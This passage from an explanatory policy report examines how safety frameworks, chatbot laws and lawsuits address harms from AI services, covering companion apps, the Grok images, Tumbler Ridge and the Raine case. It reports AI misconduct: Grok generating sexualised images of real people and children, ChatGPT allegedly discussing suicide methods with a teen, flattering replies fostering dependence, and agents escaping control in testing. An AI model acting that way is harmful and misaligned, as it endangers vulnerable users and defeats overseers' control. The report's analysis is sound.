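| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days; one death is enough | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours |
| Start | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

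### California's law on companion chatbots

Two weeks after SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. The law defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and some characters in video games. The duties fall on the operator, regardless of who trained the model, and the law sets no minimum for computing power or revenue. It would cover the companion app with the small, old model, which is below every capability threshold.

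The operator must have and publish a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

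From July 2027, operators will report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they referred users to crisis services and how they detect suicidal thoughts. The reports will give outsiders a referral count that they can now get only if a company chooses to publish it. The count will be difficult to interpret, because it might rise when more users are in crisis, when the operator's classifier improves, or when the chatbot gives hotline numbers to users who aren't in crisis.

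SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue the operator. It does not require anyone to test a chatbot before release or to withhold it if the results are bad. Most of its duties to minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age. The law still allows chatbots to send late-night messages that draw lonely adults back to the app.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year. These risks may come from the design or use of the service, and include negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being. Companies must also assess the risks before adding any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The safety frameworks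 lack a requirement like this, which is triggered by a change in the product regardless of what the model can do.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

The risks OpenAI must assess under the DSA may depend heavily on whether the law covers all of ChatGPT or only its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the DSA counts a service as a search engine only if people can, in principle, use it to search the whole web. ChatGPT has met this condition since it gained access to the internet. They say the new duties apply to its search function, and note that the 159.1 million people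 who use that function in the EU account for only part of ChatGPT's use there. When a teenager talks to ChatGPT about feeling hopeless, it may not search for anything. If OpenAI has to assess only search, its first report could include little about such conversations. If the Commission instead treats ChatGPT as one service, OpenAI will have to assess emotional reliance under the law, although its Preparedness Framework leaves this out.

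The Commission has already used the DSA against harmful design. It preliminarily found TikTok in breach because of the "rabbit hole effect" of its feed (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). On December 3, 2026, it preliminarily found Meta in breach over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures to promote false investments. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that people saw the advertisements billions of times.

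Meta can now respond. Its safety framework also covers large-scale fraud, but the test there is how much a model would help the criminals. The Commission is examining whether Meta checks who its advertisers are and gives users an adequate way to report scams. It also found that the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments, which suggests that a company can keep writing these reports without fixing the problem.

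A companion app with two million European users has none of these extra duties, because the DSA reserves them for the largest services.

### The UK Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act regulates services by what people can do on them. It covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that provide pornography. Providers must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering the worst of it, and remove it quickly when they learn of it. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must also assess the risks to them and use effective age checks to keep them away from pornography.

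The UK's Online Safety Act dates from 2023, before companion apps were common, and it covers only some chatbots. The communications regulator, Ofcom, began its first major case about AI images in January 2026. At that time, according to the law firm Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a chatbot was outside the Act if people could interact only with the bot, it did not search several websites or databases, and it could not produce pornography. AI-generated content that one user shares with others counts as user-generated content, like any other post.

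Ofcom has investigated one companion chatbot, run by the company Novi. Digital Watch's *Ofcom probes AI companion chatbot over age checks* reports that the investigation is about whether children can get pornography from the chatbot. An app that makes a fifteen-year-old emotionally dependent but offers nothing sexual could fall outside the Act altogether.

| | California SB 243 | EU Digital Services Act, rules for the largest services | UK Online Safety Act |
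|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Operators of companion chatbots | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Services for sharing content, search services and providers of pornography |
| Harms covered | Suicide and self-harm content, sexual content for minors, mistaking the bot for a person | Illegal content, and harm to minors, well-being, rights, elections and public security | Illegal content and content harmful to children |
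| Penalties | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | 2023 for the first services; January 2027 for ChatGPT | March 2025 for illegal content; July 2025 for children |

Suppose a teenager kills himself after months on a companion app whose operator rents a frontier model from a large developer. In California, the operator should have had a suicide procedure and, if it knew his age, sent him the regular reminders, but SB 53 would not require the developer to report the death. In France, the developer would have ten days to report the death under the Code if it suspected its model had contributed. In Britain, the case might depend on whether the app could search the web or produce pornography.

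### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could reply to a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress that person, and Grok posted the result publicly. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) describes how users also did this to children, and puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure by extrapolating from a sample of Grok's output.

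xAI trained the model and offers Grok as a separate chatbot, while X built a version of it into the social network. The two companies belong to the same group, but the law treats them differently.

On January 12, Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act into whether X's Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, assessed the risk of illegal images, kept people from encountering them and removed them quickly. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* reports that Ofcom concluded three weeks later that the limits of the Act prevented it from including xAI, the company that made the model, in its investigation of the network where the images spread.

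The European Commission opened its own case against X under the DSA on January 26. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports and that none mentioned Grok. In one report, X acknowledged that abusers try to evade its controls on child abuse material, yet it rated the spread of such material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. This is a strong reading of the DSA, particularly because the law requires an assessment before a company adds a high-risk function. The Commission has not yet ruled on it.

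Other authorities used laws that are not specifically about AI models or online platforms. In January, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images, relying on state laws against sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. In February, the UK's data protection regulator opened investigations into X and xAI because the images used people's personal data. Both actions covered the developer as well as the network.

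X limited Grok's image editing in January and says it now blocks edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The restrictions did not fully work. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that Grok's platform still hosted such images. Reuters found that Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

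By early December, almost a year after the images appeared, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had decided whether X broke the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator narrowed its case to illegal content on October 14. It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately. A week later, Ofcom's chair told MPs that X "has changed" (House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026).

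xAI's own safety framework did not cover the images in any useful way. A model could meet both numerical limits in the August 2025 version, on restricted requests and on lying, and still undress a child on request. SB 53 took effect on January 1, in the middle of the episode, and did not cover it either, since the harm was of a different kind from anything in the definition of catastrophic risk.

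The European Code might have applied, because xAI had signed the safety chapter and an appendix lists this sort of image as an example. xAI could argue that making such images takes no advanced ability, so the risk is not systemic. If it knew of a victim whose mental health had been seriously harmed, it would have had more trouble avoiding the duty to report that harm within 15 days.

EU lawmakers responded with a new ban in the AI Act. Since December 2, 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban applies to supplying or using a *system*. A provider can stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, according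 to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson 2026).

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported a day later that nine of the ten most popular sites for undressing people with AI were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the DSA. That is a fair question for X, but most sites that exist only to undress people are probably too small for the DSA's strictest duties, and the ban covers sites of any size.

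### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of either kind for frontier AI, but members of Congress have put forward three serious proposals to regulate models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

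The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original in July 2026 as a uniform national standard to replace a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since revised it. The new version would not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

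The July version was structured much like SB 53. It would have required developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Its incident rules were stricter than California's. Developers would have had 72 hours to report, and three of the four kinds of critical incident required no actual harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. The Hugging Face break-in would have fit those rules more easily than SB 53's.

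Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Both the MONITOR Act and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations to verify the companies' work.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the regulator could limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities. Most of this would take 18 months to come into force.

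None of the three bills is designed to regulate services. All of them would let the government stop a model, which would keep it out of companion apps, but an operator could make an approved model more affectionate or lower an app's minimum age without going back to the regulator. SAFE AI comes closest to regulating services because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could include an agent in a consumer product breaking into someone's computer. This liability fits harm to a lonely user much less well, because the user is not a third party and the persona may be doing what the operator intended.

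Schiff has put these matters in a separate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, announced in June (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). It addresses emotional dependence on chatbots and would require age estimation, crisis resources, and alerts to parents when a child is at imminent risk of harm. Independent auditors would check child safety every year, and providers would have to publish summaries of the results.

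## Who answers when a service causes harm

A law can make a company responsible for its chatbot without settling who inside the company must stop a bad launch, or whether there will be money to compensate people the chatbot harms. Accountability can mean that someone must approve a decision beforehand, explain it publicly afterwards, or pay for the damage. Safety frameworks are fairly specific about who approves a model, but they are weaker on public explanation when a service goes wrong, and they leave compensation to the courts.

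### Who signs off a model, and who signs off a launch

At Anthropic, staff experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer is an employee who carries out the policy, interprets it in doubtful cases, handles reports of violations and makes sure the work has enough resources. The two send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers create similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too.

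At Meta, the Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process, and the Director of Alignment and Risk runs it. The framework is slightly unclear about who makes the final decision. One passage allows either of them to approve a model for deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, described earlier, only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides.

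| Company | Who approves a model | Who oversees the decision | Who approves a product launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A board committee; the board can reverse the decision | No named role in the framework |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No named role in the policy |
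| Meta | The Chief AI Officer, supported by the Director of Alignment and Risk | Internal governance staff and the board | Reviewers in a company-wide process; no named role |

Meta's launch review is mandatory and other companies also have reviews, so the last column does not mean that features launch without review. But an outsider can't tell who has the authority to refuse a launch, or whom to ask about it later.

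Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously and choose among recipients. If a report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. Staff could use this process for a dispute about a weapons filter. The policy provides no route for objections to product decisions that don't violate it, such as a child-safety specialist's objection to adding midnight messages to a romantic companion app.

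OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts. In its account of the mistake, OpenAI wrote that "we" had made the decision, but it did not identify an official responsible for weighing those doubts against the metrics.

Making someone responsible for risk doesn't guarantee good judgement, and it does little if that person can't say no. OpenAI's advisers can't block a release. Anthropic has its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide jointly, which suggests that the officer could refuse, but the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. One person also couldn't review every new setting in a service that changes every day. Still, a company could make someone responsible for the total risk of a service, much as these companies have done for the total risk of a model.

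### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about the shooter's ChatGPT account since June 2025.

Automated tools had flagged conversations about gun violence, and human reviewers had examined them. According to the Journal, about a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police. Its rule at the time was to contact them only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had concluded that the conversations did not meet this standard. It contacted the police after the attack.

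OpenAI therefore knew that a user had written about violence in a way that deserved a ban, which is much weaker knowledge than advance notice of an attack. It has said that it did not see credible or imminent planning. The police already knew about the shooter's mental health problems, and had once taken guns from the home and later returned them. It is hard to say whether a warning from OpenAI would have led them to act again.

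OpenAI changed the rule within weeks. It told the Canadian government that it would now consider reporting a user even if they had not mentioned a target, a method and a time, and that it would have reported the account under the new rule. It also set up a direct contact with the national police and brought in experts on mental health and behaviour for difficult cases. In April, chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the town for the company not alerting the police.

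The ban had not kept the shooter off ChatGPT either. OpenAI disclosed after the attack that the shooter had opened a second account. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, OpenAI said that when it disables an account, it may also ban the user's other accounts and take steps to detect and stop new ones. Its Preparedness Framework lists the same controls, along with ways to test them against hackers and would-be makers of biological weapons. OpenAI has published no comparable test for users banned for violent conversations.

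Further measures followed on October 30, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if the question looks harmless. It will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and it will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons, whatever the user's reason for asking. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that shows signs that someone is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account after several such endings. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

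Most of these measures limit what a dangerous user can get from ChatGPT. They do less to address when to tell somebody outside the company, which was the question in the Tumbler Ridge case. Ending a conversation may even leave OpenAI with less evidence about what the user intends.

OpenAI also reported that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly one for every five million of its over a billion weekly users. To judge whether the new rule is better than the old one, an outsider would also need to know how many accounts OpenAI banned over violence but did not refer, how often a referral concerned a real danger, and how often police visited someone who was writing a novel. As the earlier example of a suicide classifier showed, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare, so a company that reports every flagged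 user could do a great deal of harm.

Constantin notes that OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report, on violence prevention, in early 2027. It could become the closest thing to a regular public account of this kind of service-level harm. But publication is voluntary, and so far OpenAI decides what to count. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the public first learned what OpenAI had known and decided from a newspaper.

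Neither of OpenAI's severity tests would cover the attack, because it killed far fewer than 50 people. Families of victims have since sued the company.

### Garcia and the question of what counts as a product

Courts have been considering who pays for two years. The case that did most to shape the argument concerns Character.AI, a companion app rather than a general chatbot. Megan Garcia sued its developer, Character Technologies, in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February at age 14, after months of conversations with characters on the app. She alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on it and that the company had released it without adequate protection for children. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which she alleged had contributed to the technology.

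The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed.

Much depended on whether the app was a product. Under **strict liability**, the maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the maker took reasonable care. Courts developed this rule for physical goods such as cars and ladders, and they have been reluctant to apply it to ideas, such as bad advice in a book. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for those about the ideas or expression in its conversations. She also declined to hold, at that point, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

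Her distinction fits some service-level harms well. A missing age check is a feature of the app and expresses no idea. An affectionate persona is harder to classify, because the operator designs it and the user experiences it entirely through words. If a character sounds hurt when a boy says goodnight, lawyers for his family and for the company will disagree about whether that is a design defect or expression.

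Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. The ruling let a claim of this kind survive an early challenge, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. No court decided whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death.

### Raine and the cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They claim that ChatGPT was defective and lacked adequate warnings, and that OpenAI was negligent and broke California's law on unfair business practices.

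Adam's parents say he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. They allege that it later discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help with a note. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. If this is true, the company had a detector that worked at least some of the time, and the fault was in how the service responded to the flagged messages.

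OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had thought about suicide for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards. It also pointed out that its terms of use required parental consent for minors and prohibited using the service for self-harm.

Both sides' figures could be correct, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. A court would have to decide whether those replies affected the outcome. The same problem of causation makes diffuse harm hard to measure.

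The argument about terms of use is weaker, at least as a complete defence. In product cases, courts generally ask whether the maker could have foreseen the misuse. The maker of a popular chatbot can foresee that some teenagers will use it without asking their parents, or that a person in crisis will claim to be writing a story.

None of the parents' claims requires proof that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework, which does not cover self-harm. The parents rely more on OpenAI's behaviour specification. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that, in the period before Adam's death, OpenAI weakened its rules on how ChatGPT should respond to users who talk about suicide. The specification may therefore become important evidence about a release, even though it sets no limit on releases.

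In early 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated their case with 12 other lawsuits against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination puts one judge in charge of evidence and legal questions that the cases share. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to the summary in the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

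The court was still organising the plaintiffs' side in August 2026, when Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant in the coordinated cases. The number of cases is likely to grow, since the organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the coordinated group.

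Judges have ruled on narrower questions in related cases. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling concerned the overlap with the state cases and did not decide whether ChatGPT played any part in the deaths.

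Another judge, Harold Kahn, ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked for about three weeks, until a further hearing, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. The man's former girlfriend had alleged that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her and that he used it to harass her. The order was temporary and did not establish fault, but it shows that a court can quickly restrict one person's access to a service without deciding anything about the model.

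### When a safety promise becomes evidence

Unlike the families, state governments mostly argue that OpenAI misled people about how safe its products were, so they may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

Florida sued first, in June 2026, and combined this argument with several others. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state's complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation and, like the Raines, has sued Altman personally. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive makes the final decision on a dangerous model, so in these cases the person who approves a model could also be held personally liable for the harm it causes.

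On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The states cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, safeguards that are easy to get around, and a pledge of computing power for safety research that they say OpenAI did not keep. They also argue that OpenAI used flattering replies and imitated emotion to build dependence. The harms they list include suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice, and bad tax advice.

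Few of these harms could reach a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The states don't need the harms to reach one, because a company can mislead parents about a product whether or not it could cause a catastrophe.

California's November 16 suit over the July break-in at Hugging Face comes closest to the subject of the safety frameworks. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's Attorney General argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. The complaint contrasts this with OpenAI's public assurances that it tested models in secure conditions and monitored them closely.

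Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the break-in and that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

OpenAI has not accepted the state's account of why this happened. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging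 Face hack*). The comparison with other laboratories may help OpenAI argue that the problem is difficult, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI told the public its tests were under control.

California brought the case under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from them, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. Counting 80 incidents would bring it to $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, while counting a million Californians who relied on a misleading promise would bring it to $5 billion.

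The state accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", but the opening paragraphs of the complaint do not mention the Preparedness Framework. The case relies mostly on general consumer law, and the two laws in the complaint's title do not include SB 53, which California wrote specifically for the kind of danger at issue.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What a court has decided | Role of published documents |
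|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | A defective and negligently designed companion app | Most claims could proceed; the parties then settled | Not central to the ruling |
| Raine | A defective chatbot, poor warnings and negligence | No finding of fault | The behaviour specification, as evidence |
| Eight states | Misleading claims about safety | No finding of fault | Promises to parents, age ratings and safety pledges |
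| California | Misleading claims and dangerous testing | No finding of fault | Assurances about testing and monitoring |

None of these cases depends on a company having broken a published safety framework. Plaintiffs can still present a framework in court as a promise the company did not keep, or as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

This gives companies an awkward incentive to promise less, so that their opponents have less to quote. Speaking openly about danger carries a similar risk. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in November 2026. In that suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings about catastrophe as evidence against them.

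The incentive has limits, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can't avoid the risk by publishing nothing. Saying nothing would also have done little to counter the claims in Garcia and Raine, which are mainly about design. A company that said nothing about teenagers but carelessly designed a product for them would still have to defend that design.

### A service built on another company's model

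In Raine, OpenAI both trained the model and ran the service. Deciding who pays is harder when one company trains the model and another runs the service. Suppose the operator of the romantic companion app rents its model from a large developer, and a user is harmed partly because of the midnight messages and partly because the model became less careful after several hours of conversation.

American product law has a rule for component makers that could apply here. They are generally liable if the component itself was defective, or if they were substantially involved in fitting it into the final product and this made the product defective. A company that sells sound brake pads is not liable because someone else installed them badly. Under this rule, the developer would probably not be liable for the midnight messages. It might be liable for a model that deteriorates in long conversations, if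 a court accepted that a model can be a defective component.

Judge Conway allowed a claim of this kind to proceed against Google in Garcia, as the alleged maker of a component of Character.AI. The case settled, so nobody knows whether the claim would have succeeded. Google's alleged ties to the app were also much closer than those of a developer that sells model access to thousands of customers and never sees most of their products.

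Regulators face the same choice when they decide which company must invest in safety. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* explains how a rule that applies only to the operator can make a product less safe, even though the operator seems the natural candidate because it knows the users. Its author worked with the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari on a game-theoretic model in which a developer and an operator each choose how much to invest in safety and performance, taking the other's choice into account.

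An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Without any rule, the developer contributes six units of safety and the operator adds two, so the product reaches eight. A new law then requires the operator to ensure that its product reaches at least seven. The developer knows that the operator must now fill any gap up to seven, so it cuts its own contribution to three. The operator adds four units instead of two to comply, but the product's safety has fallen from eight to seven.

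The researchers found that this can happen when a rule is weak, meaning it requires no more safety than the companies would have provided anyway. Well-chosen requirements for both companies let each invest knowing that the other must do so too. In some of the cases the researchers modelled, this gave customers a safer and better product and left both companies better off.

This result comes from a mathematical model and, as the article notes, does not measure the effect of any existing law. A real developer may have less freedom to cut back. OpenAI both sells access to its models and uses them in ChatGPT, so training a model less carefully would endanger its own users and invite more lawsuits. It could more easily cut protections outside the weights, such as API monitoring, if it expected its customers to provide their own.

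Developers already help with some of this work. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced written safety policies that other companies can use with gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, to build filters for teenage users. These could help a small operator that can't afford its own child psychologists. But an operator can ignore the policies, and offering them does not commit OpenAI to checking whether anyone uses them.

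A developer could also use its contracts to address harm from services built on its models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the company's policy. The timing is useful because the review happens before another company's product reaches the public. But the review covers only the catastrophic risks in the policy, so the officer could approve a partnership with a companion app without considering how the app affects lonely people.

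### A provider that cannot pay

People with a right to compensation can collect only what the defendant can pay. Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, had announced its bankruptcy on October 12. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It said a buyer won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

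If an AI company goes bankrupt, private lawsuits against it, including those by injured users, normally stop while the court deals with its debts. Lenders with a claim on specific assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy. People who have sued over an injury usually share what is left with the other ordinary creditors.

Suppose a company's assets sell for $32 million, secured lenders are owed $20 million and the process costs $7 million. That leaves $5 million for families and other ordinary creditors. If their valid claims total $100 million, they will get five cents on the dollar. The debts in this example are invented, but in a case like this a family could win every argument about defective design and still receive very little.

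A service can keep running after the company behind it can no longer pay for the harm it caused. Under American law, a bankruptcy court can often let a buyer take over a business free of claims against the previous owner. Character.AI says that its service will keep running and that user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. Those chats are some of the most private records a person can create, and they may also be an injured user's main evidence.

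When a company goes bankrupt, a state can generally continue a case to protect public safety and obtain an order against a dangerous practice, but it can't simply collect a fine ahead of the other creditors. If a companion app's operator has no money, an order to change the app's design may therefore be more useful than damages, provided the order also binds whoever buys the app.

Insurance is the usual remedy when a defendant can't pay, but it may not be available for the largest risks. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning concerns harm on the scale that the safety frameworks address. The injuries alleged against companion apps look more like those that insurers already cover for drugs and medical devices, where many people bring claims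 over the same product. An insurer would still need to estimate how often a particular app causes harm, and operators publish almost none of the figures needed to do so.

The families in the Garcia settlement could sue Google as well as Character.AI. A user harmed by a small app may have no second company to sue, especially if the operator downloaded a model's weights and built everything else itself.

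## Ways to extend the frameworks to services, and the objections

Lawsuits come after the harm, and a bankrupt company may never pay what it owes. A safety framework can work earlier, because the company has said in advance when it will hold back a release. The argument for applying the frameworks to services has four premises:

1. Safety frameworks exist to prevent serious harm.
2. Services cause serious harm that tests of the model miss.
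3. The company controls the service.
4. No other document binds the company as firmly.

### Testing the premises

The word "serious" has to mean the same thing in the first two premises, and at present it doesn't. Companies wrote their frameworks for catastrophes, while most of the harms chatbots are alleged to cause affect one person at a time. The argument therefore needs the further premise that testing before release and holding back a product that fails are also worthwhile for smaller harms that happen often. A few companies have already accepted this for some harms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but a minority also cover unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation.

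The claim that services *cause* serious harm goes further than the evidence. No court has yet found that a chatbot caused a user's death. But the frameworks don't require proof of past harm for biological weapons, so a serious risk from services should be enough, and there is good evidence of one. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update passed the company's tests, and parental alerts failed repeatedly on Common Sense Media's accounts. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites earlier research in which risk built up gradually over a conversation and checks on keywords or single replies missed it. It also warns that seemingly supportive behaviour can foster unhealthy reliance, especially in people who were already vulnerable.

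A company clearly controls a service that it runs itself. OpenAI accepts in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) that responsibility for young people's safety should not fall mainly on them or their parents, and that companies must build in suitable safeguards by default. But a developer lacks that control when a customer runs the service, and a small operator probably has no safety framework to extend. Broader frameworks would therefore cover ChatGPT but miss many companion apps.

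The last premise is the weakest. Laws bind a company more firmly than its own documents do. Among those documents, the framework stands out because a usage policy or behaviour specification rarely states when the company must delay a launch. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but that law concerns catastrophic risk, so a new chapter on companion apps might not gain the same legal force.

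With these corrections, the argument supports a published rule that can delay a service's launch, but it doesn't show that this rule belongs in the same document as the rules on biological weapons.

### OpenAI's safeguards from training to release

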